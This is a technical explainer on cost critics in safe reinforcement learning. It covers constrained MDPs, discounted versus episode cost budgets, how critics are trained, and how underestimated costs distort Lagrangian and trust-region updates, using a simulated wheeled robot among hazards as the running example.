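# Cost critics in safe reinforcement learning: how they are learned and how their errors cause constraint violations

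## Constrained reinforcement learning and the cost value function

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which marks harm or rule-breaking. The aim is to maximise reward while keeping the cost under a limit.

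An agent's future cost is unknown partway through a task, so many methods train a predictor called the cost critic, usually a neural network, to estimate it, and adjust the agent's behaviour according to the estimate. When the critic underestimates the cost, behaviour that breaks the limit is treated as acceptable. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) identify this underestimation as a key cause of constraint violations during the training of safe reinforcement learning methods.

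The running example is a simulated wheeled robot that Ray, Achiam and Amodei built to test safe methods in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The robot has two driven wheels and must reach a goal on a flat floor, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. The state consists of sensor readings of the robot's own motion and of the direction and distance of nearby objects. An action is a pair of numbers, one for each wheel. The policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. The robot receives reward for moving towards the goal and for reaching it. Hazards are scattered over the floor as circles that the robot can drive straight through. Each time step has a cost of 1 if the robot is inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. An attempt, or episode, lasts 1,000 steps, and the budget is 25 unsafe steps per episode.

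A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step. Ray and colleagues object that no one can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the robot remains unsafe, and if it is too large, the robot may not learn anything. With a budget of 25 unsafe steps, the designer at least knows what the number means.

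### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal version of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it as an ordinary sequential decision problem (states, actions, transition probabilities, a distribution of starting states and a reward) plus one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost c and budget d, the task is to find the policy π that solves

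maximise J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]  subject to  J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] ≤ d

where r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t. E stands for the average over everything random: the starting layout, the motion of the world and the policy's own choices. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks whatever comes later. At γ = 0.99 a cost 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of its face value, and a cost 500 steps away for less than 0.007. J_C is the expected discounted cost. Policies with J_C ≤ d are feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the most reward.

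### Cost value functions

J_C is one number for a whole policy. To improve the policy, a learner needs to know where the cost comes from, and three functions break it down:

- V_C(s) is the expected discounted cost from state s onwards if the agent follows π. Averaged over starting states, V_C gives J_C.
- Q_C(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards.
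- A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s) is the cost advantage: how much more cost action a brings than the policy's average choice in that state.

Suppose the robot can drive straight through a hazard or steer around it. If it goes straight, it enters the hazard two steps from now, spends three steps inside and meets no other hazards. Then Q_C is 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴, about 2.91, for going straight and 0 for the detour. If the policy picks each half the time, V_C is about 1.46, and the cost advantages are about +1.46 for going straight and −1.46 for the detour.

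The Bellman equation ties the value at one step to the value at the next:

Q_C(s, a) = E[ c(s, a) + γ Q_C(s′, a′) ]

with s′ the next state and a′ the action that π picks there. In the example, Q_C one step closer to the hazard is 2.94. The present step costs nothing, so today's value is 0.99 × 2.94, again 2.91. A learner can use this relation to train on single steps without waiting for an episode to finish. It does not know the true Q_C on the right-hand side, though, so it puts its own current prediction there, a practice known as bootstrapping.

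All three functions are defined for one particular policy. Whenever training changes the policy, the true Q_C changes too, so the cost critic has to estimate a quantity that keeps changing.

### Ranking and level

Q_C is defined in the same way as the reward value function, with cost in place of reward, but an error that is harmless in one estimate can matter in the other. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a reward estimate can be far from the true value and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly. If the true reward values of two routes are 12 and 10 and the estimates are 8 and 6, the robot still picks the better route.

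Suppose two routes have true discounted costs of 3.0 and 1.0, and the limit is 2.5. A critic that underestimates every cost by 1.0 gives 2.0 and 0.0. The order and the difference are still correct, but the first route now appears to be within the limit, and since it is probably the shorter one, the policy will drift towards it. The cost advantage A_C can't be used to detect this error, because a constant error cancels when V_C is subtracted from Q_C, which leaves A_C correct.

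The wrong level also carries over into the rest of training. Many methods put a weight on cost in the policy's objective, the Lagrange multiplier, and raise or lower it according to which side of the limit the estimate falls on. Wu and colleagues note that in the idealised version of this scheme the best weight is infinite if the estimated cost exceeds the limit and zero if it does not, so a slight error near the limit can reverse the correction completely. (Ranking is not quite enough for reward either once a method trades reward against cost, since the sizes of the reward differences then matter. The absolute level still does not.)

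### An episode budget on a discounted scale

Even a critic with no error can be a poor guide to whether a policy is within budget if it measures a different quantity from the one the budget limits. The robot's budget is a plain count over an episode, whereas J_C discounts future costs. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) notes that the limit must be on the same scale as J_C, yet many tasks set it as an undiscounted episode sum. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the constraint with a discounted cost but scores trained policies by their episode cost against a limit of 25.

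*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a conversion. If unsafe steps occur at a steady rate over N steps, the matching discounted limit is

d = rate × (1 − γ^N) / (1 − γ)

which for long episodes is close to rate / (1 − γ). For the robot the rate is 25/1,000 = 0.025, and at γ = 0.99 the limit comes to about 2.5. On this scale an error of 0.1 in the critic is worth one unsafe step per episode. Leaving the number 25 unconverted would be a serious mistake, since a discounted cost of 25 corresponds to a steady rate of one step in four, or 250 unsafe steps per episode.

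The conversion rests on the steady rate, and real hazards need not oblige. The following values come straight from the definition of J_C, seen from the start of the episode at γ = 0.99:

| Pattern of unsafe steps | Count in 1,000 steps | Discounted cost | Against the limit of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 25 | about 2.5 | at the limit |
| The first three steps | 3 | 2.97 | over |
| All after step 500 | 25 | at most 0.16 | far under |
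| Every step after step 500 | 500 | 0.65 | under |

The third row follows because each step after the 500th has a weight of at most 0.0066, and 25 × 0.0066 is about 0.16. The last row is worrying because a robot that parks in a hazard for the second half of the episode uses twenty times its budget but easily satisfies the discounted constraint, even though the critic has made no error. The second row shows the opposite fault, where an episode with very little cost fails the discounted constraint.

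The severity of this problem depends on where a method evaluates the critic. Wu and colleagues constrain the average of Q_C over all the states that the policy visits, not only the starting states. A late unsafe step then counts in the value of every state leading up to it, and 25 late unsafe steps give an average of about 2.5. The average instead underweights early unsafe steps, because few states come before them, and 25 at the very beginning give only about 0.3.

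Another option is to drop the discount. Ray and colleagues define their constraint as the expected undiscounted sum of costs over the episode, which matches the budget exactly, but the critic must then predict values up to 1,000 instead of 100. According to Lim and Yoo, implementations commonly estimate this total from the measured costs of finished episodes instead of from the critic. That works as long as episodes finish between updates. In the massively parallel simulation that Lim and Yoo study, each update uses thousands of short fragments and often no episode has ended, so the total has to be estimated from the fragments or the critic.

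### Averages and single steps

A limit of 25 expected unsafe steps per episode still allows some episodes to have many more. For example, a policy meets this limit if it avoids every hazard in nine episodes out of ten and spends 250 steps in a hazard in the tenth, because its average is exactly 25.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing the constraint. One keeps the total but requires it to stay within the limit with probability 1, which rules out the bad tenth episode. A chance constraint limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Since that probability can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, a small enough expected budget also enforces a chance constraint: an undiscounted budget of 0.01 keeps the probability of any violation at or below 1%. A budget of 25 gives no such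 protection. The strictest forms apply at every step, for instance

P[ c(s_t, a_t) ≤ limit ] = 1 for every t

and with a cost of 0 or 1 and a limit of 0, the robot may not touch a hazard even once. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with a rule of this kind, h(x_t) ≤ 0 at all times, where h marks out the safe region. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, regard such rules as essential for driving and robot manipulation, and also as among the hardest to enforce. A discounted sum is a poor fit for them, and methods for every-step safety often learn a worst-case value instead.

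*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses an intermediate formulation that keeps the expected discounted cost but bounds it after every history the policy can reach, not only from the start. If the robot's threshold were 2.5 throughout, the late hazards that J_C misses would violate this constraint, because a run of 25 unsafe steps has a discounted cost of about 22 when discounting starts at step 500.

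### During training and after it

The definition of a CMDP constrains the policy that training produces but not the policies tried during training, which can do damage on a physical robot. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only at convergence. They instead require J_C(π_n) ≤ d for the policy of every episode n. Meeting this requirement takes some prior knowledge, because without it no first step can count as safe. They assume a model of the robot's dynamics with a known bound on its error, and at least one starting policy that is safe under every version of the dynamics the model allows.

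Within one training run, a method can exceed the cost limit while collecting data but meet it at test time. On-policy methods learn only from data that the current policy gathers, so a single limit covers both data collection and testing. Off-policy methods reuse older data and often collect new data with a different, more exploratory policy. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) apply the same limit d to both phases and stress that off-policy methods do not automatically meet it while collecting data. They cite ORAC, an earlier off-policy method that performs well at test time but does not enforce the limit during exploration. Gao and colleagues found that on-policy methods also underestimate costs during training, so on-policy training is not safe by default either.

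Ray and colleagues therefore report both the average episode cost of the final policy and the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps. A cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode met the budget of 25. Even at that rate, the wheeled robot takes 250,000 unsafe steps over its 10 million steps of training.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

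The robot comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks for measuring progress towards agents that respect constraints while training. It combines three robots (a simple point, the wheeled car and a four-legged "doggo") with three tasks: reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. Of the 27 standard environments, 18 contain penalised hazards or objects. The layout changes at random every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe path. The suite supplies the costs, but the user sets the limit on them.

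In the first results, safe methods earned considerably less reward than unconstrained ones, and not all of them were safe. Averaged over the 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm with an adjustable weight on cost, ended training with under 3% of the excess cost of its unconstrained counterpart and about a quarter of the reward. Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam and colleagues designed to stay near the limit at every update, kept 78% of the reward but also 59% of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues attributed the remaining excess cost to approximation errors.

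Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite as Safety-Gymnasium after the software link to its physics simulator lost support. They added robots, camera-based and multi-agent tasks, speed limits for walking robots and a library of 16 algorithms. On the easier constrained goal task for the car, four of their eight safe single-agent methods finished with costs above the limit of 25. Constrained Policy Optimization's cost was 1.63 times the limit. Another method's cost was 2.47 times the limit, higher than the unconstrained baseline's 2.38, and it earned almost no reward.

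Both suites are still in use in 2026. Li and colleagues test on the car's button tasks, and Lim and Yoo have rebuilt Safety Gym tasks for parallel hardware. Scores are not directly comparable across papers because researchers choose their own cost limits. Li and colleagues set the limit at 10 for navigation and 5 for the speed tasks, while Ray and colleagues used 25.

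## What a cost critic predicts and how it is trained

The Bellman equation turns almost directly into a training rule. An off-policy learner keeps a replay buffer, a store of single steps, each with its state s, action a, observed cost c and next state s′. Training the critic then repeats four operations:

1. Draw a random batch of steps from the buffer.
2. For each step, let the current policy choose an action a′ in s′, and compute the target y = c + γ Q̄(s′, a′).
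3. Adjust the critic's weights a little to reduce the squared error (Q̂(s, a) − y)², averaged over the batch.
4. Move the weights of Q̄ a small fraction of the way towards those of Q̂.

Q̂ is the cost critic and Q̄ is the target network, a delayed copy of the critic. If the targets were computed with the critic itself, each update to the critic would also change the targets, and both could diverge. The whole procedure is called temporal-difference learning.

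In the example of the robot that drives straight at a hazard two steps away, the true Q_C is 2.91. Suppose the critic predicts 2.0 and the target network predicts 2.4 for the next step. The robot is still outside the hazard, so c = 0 and the target is 0.99 × 2.4, about 2.38. The squared error is 0.14, and the update raises the prediction slightly. But the target is about 0.5 too low, because 2.4 should have been 2.94, and this training step can't correct that. The correction has to come from steps inside the hazard, where observed costs of 1 enter the targets, and it takes many updates to reach the earlier states. Wu and colleagues point out that errors spread the same way, since an estimate that is too low is used in the targets for the state-action pairs before it.

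### Whole episodes and mixtures

The alternative is to wait for the end of the episode and add up the discounted costs that followed. This whole-episode (or Monte Carlo) estimate doesn't use the critic's predictions, so it is correct on average however poor the critic is, but it has high variance. If the robot picks the straight route half the time, single episodes give 2.91 or 0 around a mean of 1.46, and it takes about 210 of them to bring the standard error down to 0.1, which is equivalent to one unsafe step per episode. Whole-episode totals also describe the policy that produced them, so they go out of date when the policy changes. Temporal-difference targets are less prone to this because the current policy chooses a′ afresh each time.

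On-policy methods mostly mix the two. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) gives the usual recipe, which for cost reads

Â_C(t) = δ_t + (γw) δ_{t+1} + (γw)² δ_{t+2} + …  with  δ_t = c_t + γ V̂_C(s_{t+1}) − V̂_C(s_t)

where V̂_C is the learned estimate of V_C. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 (papers write it λ, the same letter as the Lagrange multiplier). At w = 0 a single observed cost enters and the critic supplies the rest, which keeps the variance low but passes on any error in V̂_C. At w = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the whole-episode total minus the starting prediction, which adds no bias to the policy update but is noisy.

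The baselines in *SafeExplorer* (2026) use a common setting, w = 0.95 and γ = 0.99 for both reward and cost. Each term's weight is then 0.94 times that of the one before. If the critic fails to predict a hazard 50 steps ahead, that hazard has a weight below 0.05 in the estimate, compared with 0.61 under the discount alone. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the critic for anything more than a few dozen steps away.

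*SB-TRPO* (2025), a method for hard constraints, includes a direct comparison. On the car's goal task, whole-episode estimates gave a safety probability of 0.66 and a safe reward of 1.4, against 0.40 and 5.9 for the mixture. That looks like a clear win for safety, but raising the method's own safety parameter from 0.75 to 0.8 brought the mixture to 0.62 and 2.3. Most of the difference was therefore a trade that another setting could make just as well. (On a swimming robot the whole-episode version earned more reward at about equal safety, though with a very wide spread between runs.)

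### The quantities critics predict

Q_C is only one of several things a critic can learn to predict. The choice depends partly on the signal the environment provides.

| Quantity | Formula | Signal needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] | A cost at every step |
| Probability of failure | E[ Σ c_t ], where c_t = 1 only at a failure that ends the episode | A yes-or-no failure signal |
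| Constraint decay function | E[ γ^N ], where N is the number of steps to the first violation | A yes-or-no violation signal |
| Safety over a fixed horizon | P( no failure in the next H steps ) | The time of each failure, and a record of H further steps |
| Conditional value at risk | The average of the cumulative cost over its worst fraction α | A cost at every step |

A critic that predicts **expected cumulative cost** can easily get the overall level wrong. If each step costs 0 or 1 and γ = 0.99, its output can range from 0 to 100, but an error of a few tenths can change whether a policy appears to meet a limit of 2.5. Predictions also tend to be too low, because policy updates favour actions with low predicted cost.

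**Probability of failure** is the same sum with a special signal. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, give a cost of 1 at a catastrophic failure and end the episode there. No episode can then cost more than 1, so the expected total equals the probability of failure. That holds only without a discount, and critics usually need one. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train their safety critic on the target

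I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ Q̄(s′, a′)

where I(s) is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.99 a certain failure 100 steps away comes out as 0.37. Read as a probability, this is far too low.

**The constraint decay function** follows the same recursion. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes the two by use: the safety critic estimates the probability of violation in a random system, while the decay function measures closeness to violation in a deterministic one. The decay function ranges from 1 for a state already in violation to 0 for a state that never leads to one. If it includes an expectation over random outcomes, however, the two targets are identical and differ only in interpretation. A value of 0.37 could mean a certain violation in 100 steps or a 37% chance of one right now, and the two cases cannot be told apart from the critic's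 output.

*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the cost value function and the decay function are both valid and define the same region of safe states, so with exact values the choice between them would matter little for a rule that allows no violations. The choice matters more when the values are learned. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that the decay function's targets are never negative, so approximation error makes the learned value positive almost everywhere, and a test for exactly zero would reject nearly every state. They instead accept values up to 0.1. At γ = 0.99, that threshold also accepts states from which a violation is certain to occur 230 steps later.

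A critic that predicts **safety over a fixed horizon** does not need to estimate a discounted value, and its labels come from observed outcomes rather than predictions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train such a critic for a simulated four-legged robot. They label a state 1 if the episode does not terminate within the next H steps and 0 if it does, and train a classifier on these labels with an extra term that keeps predictions at neighbouring steps consistent. One source of error is that a state is labelled safe even if the robot falls at step H + 1. Lengthening the horizon helps up to a point, but Ju and colleagues found that critics with long horizons are harder to train and can become over-cautious in changed conditions.

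The weighting also raises the predicted safety, because an unsafe label counts for less the further off the failure is, by a factor of γ_label for each step. If γ_label were 0.9, a state with an even chance of a fall 20 steps later would get a predicted safety of 0.89 instead of 0.5. Drawing a fixed share of each batch from unsafe examples can lower the predicted safety. The output is therefore better read as a score than as a probability.

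### WCSAC and the tail of the cost

A policy that spends 250 steps in a hazard in one episode out of ten, and none in the rest, meets a budget of 25 on average. Its conditional value at risk (CVaR) at α = 0.1, the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes, is 250.

Worst-case soft actor-critic, or WCSAC, puts the constraint on this tail average. Yang, Simão and colleagues introduced it in *WCSAC* (2021) and developed it in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022). It builds on soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy method that encourages the policy to keep some randomness. The simpler version assumes that the cumulative cost follows a normal distribution and trains one network for its mean and another for its variance. The tail average is then

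CVaR_α = Q_C + k_α √Var  with  k_α = φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At α = 0.1 the factor k_α is about 1.75. The variance has a Bellman equation of its own, whose target contains the square of the predicted mean, so an error in the mean carries over into the variance.

The normal assumption can be badly wrong for the rare, large costs that matter. For the policy with one bad episode in ten, the standard deviation is 75. Even with the exact mean and variance, the formula estimates the tail average as 25 + 1.75 × 75, or about 156, when the true value is 250.

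The second version of WCSAC drops the assumption and learns quantiles. The network takes a fraction u between 0 and 1 as an extra input and predicts the value that the cumulative cost stays below with probability u. The training target is again an observed cost plus a discounted prediction, but the loss is asymmetric. For u = 0.9, a prediction below the target is penalized nine times as much as one equally far above it. Averaging the outputs for u between 1 − α and 1 gives the tail estimate. Yang and colleagues caution that the smoothed loss they use in practice may bias the learned distribution.

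In the tests, both versions had a limit of 25 on the average cost of the worst half of episodes. On a Safety Gym goal task, the normal version reached 38.3 and the quantile version 22.6. On the car's button task, they reached 63.0 and 20.1. The quantile version stayed under the limit on both tasks but got almost nothing done on the button task, where its reward was 0.64, compared with 7.06 for the normal version and 21.36 for an unconstrained agent.

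It is less clear that a better estimate of the tail explains the quantile version's gain. With α = 1, both versions constrain only the mean, yet the quantile version met the limit on the goal task (23.4) and the normal version did not (40.4). Yang and colleagues hypothesise that quantile learning may help exploration and reduce overfitting. In the normal version, they observed that the Lagrange multiplier settled early at a small value because the estimated cost was below the limit while the real cost was above it. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) criticises WCSAC for this problem because its multiplier follows the critic's own estimate of the tail, so an early underestimate leaves the penalty too weak.

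*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports less encouraging results for navigation. Tetteh and Fleming ran the final policies of five standard algorithms for 100 episodes per training run and found that the cost of the worst tenth of episodes, the tail, was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. On the point robot's goal task, Constrained Policy Optimization met the budget with a mean cost of 19, but its tail cost was 139. A critic with 32 quantiles did not solve the problem there, because as the penalty grew, reward fell towards zero while the tail cost stayed above about 130. On two speed-limited running tasks, similar critics brought the tail within budget and kept the reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail control works where the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Their results do not contradict WCSAC's, because the worst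 tenth is a much stricter test than the worst half. The mismatch between discounted predictions and undiscounted episode totals affects tails as well as means.

### Rare costs, moving targets and scale

A robot that exactly meets its budget has a cost of zero on 97.5% of its steps. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small example of the extreme case, where the training data happen to contain no unsafe events. A safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, an unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the budget is 0. The learned cost is 0 for both actions, so the policy picks the unsafe one. The policy then incurs real costs, which raise the Lagrange multiplier at every update, but the multiplier is applied to a predicted cost difference of zero. Raising it therefore has no effect on the policy until the learned cost changes.

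One remedy is to replace the yes-or-no signal with graded costs, such as the force of a collision or the distance to a hazard, as *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) does. The critic can then learn from these costs before the most serious failures occur. But the budget no longer counts unsafe steps, so it has to be reset. A sparse binary signal also caused problems for *COP-Q* (2026), a robot-control method that relies on how the estimates of several critics vary together. The critics' estimates hardly differed, the method lost its safety advantage over a simpler pair of critics, and training became unstable on two of the robots.

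*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) instead spreads a sparse cost over the steps of the episode, keeping each episode's total unchanged. This gives the critic a denser target, and the same policies remain feasible when costs are summed without a discount. With a discount, they may not, because moving part of a cost from step 500 to step 100 makes it count for far more.

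The critic's target also moves as the policy changes, and the target network adds a lag. If the target network closes 0.5% of the gap at each update, it needs about 140 updates to cover half of a change. Old data can add further error. Srinivasan and colleagues take the next action a′ in their target from the data, and they warn that if the buffer still holds steps from an early, random policy, the critic can rate a cautious action as dangerous because reckless actions followed it. They therefore train the safety critic only on episodes from policies that the critic already constrains.

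Scale causes a less obvious problem. *BCPPO* (2026), an on-policy method, rescales the advantages in each batch to mean zero and unit variance, which keeps reward and cost comparable in the policy update. Rescaling preserves the ranking of actions but not the original magnitudes, so a batch in which all actions cost nearly the same produces as strong a signal as one in which costs differ widely. The comparison with the budget therefore has to use unscaled costs. The *SafeExplorer* baselines normalise rewards but not costs. The multiplier also has to match the size of the reward. Tetteh and Fleming needed multipliers of about 0.06 to 0.15 on navigation tasks, where reward values are in the tens, and 20 to 30 on running tasks, where they are in the thousands.

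### Episodes cut short

The buffer must also record why an episode ended. If it ended in failure, no further cost can follow and the target is c alone. If it reached a time limit, costs would have continued, so the target should keep its predicted term. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as standard practice. Treating a time limit as a true ending makes the critic underestimate cost even without noise. If a robot takes unsafe steps at a steady rate of 0.025, the expected discounted cost is 2.5 from any state, but the faulty targets would give 1.6 for a state 100 steps before the limit and 0.025 at the last step. The robot's sensors do not show the time, so the error spreads to similar states earlier in the episode.

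Some methods deliberately end the episode at a violation. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) argues that an ideal policy never breaks the constraint, so the agent doesn't need to learn what to do afterwards. *CaT* (2024), a method for legged robots, objects that the agent then learns nothing about recovering. It instead ends the agent's future reward with a probability that grows with the size of the violation. Ending the episode suits a walking robot that can't continue after a fall, but it suits the wheeled robot poorly, because 25 unsafe steps are allowed and getting out of a hazard quickly is part of the task. A critic trained on episodes that stop at first contact would give the same value to brushing a hazard and to staying in it.

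### Measuring a critic's error

Researchers can measure a cost critic's error in simulation by freezing the current policy, running it for many episodes and subtracting the average discounted cost from the critic's prediction. A negative difference means the critic underestimates the cost. Wu and colleagues use 100 episodes, while Gao and colleagues use 1,000 and repeat the comparison for various states.

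The number of episodes limits how small an error the check can detect. If the discounted cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is 0.3 after 100 episodes, equivalent to three unsafe steps per episode, and about 0.1 after 1,000, equivalent to one. A hundred episodes are enough to reveal a severe bias, but not to establish that a critic is accurate near the cost limit. The result also depends on where in the episode the measurement starts. A measurement that begins 100 steps before the time limit captures only 63% of a steady cost, so a correct critic that includes costs beyond the time limit would appear to overestimate.

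The more serious gap is that the check can miss errors in states the policy rarely visits. Suppose the robot enters a dangerous corner once in 1,000 episodes, and the critic's prediction there is too low by 20. A run of 100 episodes has a 90% chance of missing the corner, and a run of 1,000 still has a 37% chance. Even with unlimited episodes, the error would shift the average by only 0.02. Errors of opposite sign can also cancel in the average. The check also covers only actions the current policy takes, while the next policy update depends on predictions for actions it has not yet tried. If the critic's prediction for one of those actions is too low, the policy will move towards it, and the check will reveal the error only after violations have begun.

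Bethell and colleagues map each critic's predicted cost across the floor in a harder version of the car's goal task and compare it with the true cost. The ordinary critic underestimated the hazard boundaries, and a deliberately cautious one predicted high cost across nearly the whole floor. Such a map can include places the policy avoids, but it requires knowing the true cost and having a state simple enough to draw.

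## How the cost estimate steers the policy

Training methods use the cost estimate in three main ways. They multiply it by a weight and subtract it from the policy's objective, use it to limit each policy update, or use it to reject individual actions before the agent takes them. The same critic error can be harmless in one use and serious in another.

### The Lagrangian policy gradient

A Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with

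min over λ ≥ 0, max over π:  E[ Q_R(s, a) ] − λ ( E[ Q_C(s, a) ] − d )

where Q_R is the reward counterpart of Q_C and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. In the off-policy version that *SGPC* (2026) sets out, the policy network shifts towards actions that minimise −Q̂_R + λQ̂_C. On-policy versions make an action more likely when its combined advantage A_R − λA_C is positive. The multiplier then changes by

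λ ← max( 0, λ + η (Ĵ_C − d) )

where η is a step size and Ĵ_C is an estimate of the current policy's cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation.

The critic's error affects the policy update through the predicted cost difference between actions. Driving straight through the hazard has a true cost value of 2.91, and the detour has a value of 0. Suppose the straight route also brings 2 more reward. With a correct critic, the update favours the detour once λ exceeds 2/2.91, or about 0.69. If the critic predicts only 1.5 for the straight route, λ has to exceed 2/1.5, or about 1.33. At λ = 1, the update therefore favours the route through the hazard only because of the critic's error.

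### When the critic drives the multiplier

Some methods also take Ĵ_C from the critic. For example, Wu and colleagues' off-policy method compares the critic's average prediction with the budget. If the estimate falls on the wrong side of the budget, the multiplier moves in the wrong direction.

Suppose the budget is 25, the true cost is 28 and the critic's estimate, converted to the same scale, is 22. The step size is 0.05 and λ starts at 1. If both costs stay fixed for a few updates, the multiplier develops as follows:

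| | Using the estimate, 22 | Using the true cost, 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Change per update | 0.05 × (22 − 25) = −0.15 | 0.05 × (28 − 25) = +0.15 |
| λ after 3 updates | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| λ after 7 updates | 0 | 2.05 |

After seven updates the multiplier λ is zero, and the policy is trained on reward alone. If the critic stays 6 too low, λ starts to rise again only when the true cost passes 31. If training settles with a positive λ, the estimated cost is therefore 25 and the true cost is 31. A larger step size would only bring λ to zero sooner.

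Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, states that, in general, a steady bias in the critic leaves the real cost off target by the size of the bias. Baelde adds that a designer can measure this offset against the real cost and shift the target to compensate, which in the example means aiming for an estimated cost of 19. The correction fails if the bias changes, which is a risk because the values the critic is trained to predict change with the policy.

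### When measured cost drives the multiplier

The alternative is to use the total measured cost of recent episodes as Ĵ_C. Baelde found that three standard codebases do this, using the critic for the policy update and measured cost for the multiplier. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes HASAC-Lag, an off-policy multi-agent method that does the same. If the measured cost is 28, the multiplier rises by 0.15 per update, whatever the critic predicts.

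This makes the method robust to some critic errors. A constant error still cancels in the cost advantage. If the critic halves every cost difference, the multiplier can keep rising until it is about twice its usual size, which restores the correct penalty.

The multiplier cannot correct a critic error that varies from place to place. Suppose the robot spends 26 unsafe steps per episode in a corner hazard to which the critic assigns no cost, and 2 steps in other hazards. The measured total of 28 raises the multiplier, and the policy responds by avoiding the other hazards. That brings the cost down to 26 at best, which is still over the limit, so the multiplier correctly keeps rising by 0.05 per update. But because of the critic's error, the policy gives up more and more reward to avoid the other hazards and is still not trained to avoid the corner.

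*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a run in which the cost critic of its soft actor-critic baseline fell to about −800, when the possible range was 0 to 100, and the return collapsed. The baseline updates λ from realised episode costs, but the policy was minimising λQ̂_C, and nothing stopped the predictions from falling. The baseline now has a floor of zero on the critic's output, which prevents the collapse, but the critic can still predict 0 where the true cost is 20.

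Using two different cost signals can also cause instability when the environment changes. Baelde studies automated bidding for advertisements, where the same bid buys a different amount of advertising at 3 a.m. and at 9 p.m. Measured spending reflects such a change immediately, while a critic trained on recent data lags behind. In Baelde's analysis, this mismatch can make the policy and multiplier oscillate with growing amplitude if the environment cycles at about twice their natural frequency. In one test setting, the multiplier of a plain Lagrangian agent locked into such an oscillation in 29 of 50 runs. Using the critic for both updates suppressed the oscillation but brought the steady offset. The wheeled robot's hazards follow the same rules throughout training, so using the critic for both updates would help little there, and measured cost is the better signal for the multiplier.

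### The trust-region constraint

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) does not carry a multiplier from one update to the next. At each update, Achiam and colleagues look for the policy π that maximises the expected reward advantage subject to

J_C(π_k) + (1 / (1 − γ)) E[ A_C(s, a) ] ≤ d  and  D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

where π_k is the current policy. The first term is its cost, measured from fresh episodes. The second is the predicted change in cost, averaged over the states that π_k visits and the actions that π would take there. D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the action probabilities have moved, and δ sets the size of the trust region within which the prediction should be reliable.

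At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) multiplies any error in the average cost advantage by 100. Suppose the measured discounted cost is 2.4 and the limit is 2.5. The update may then raise the average cost advantage by up to 0.001. If it uses this whole allowance and the critic's estimate is 0.002 too low, the true average is 0.003 and the new cost is 2.4 + 0.3 = 2.7, equivalent to about 27 unsafe steps per episode. The error does not accumulate, because the next update starts from the measured cost of 2.7. But if the critic makes the same error again, an update that uses its whole allowance leaves the cost at 2.7.

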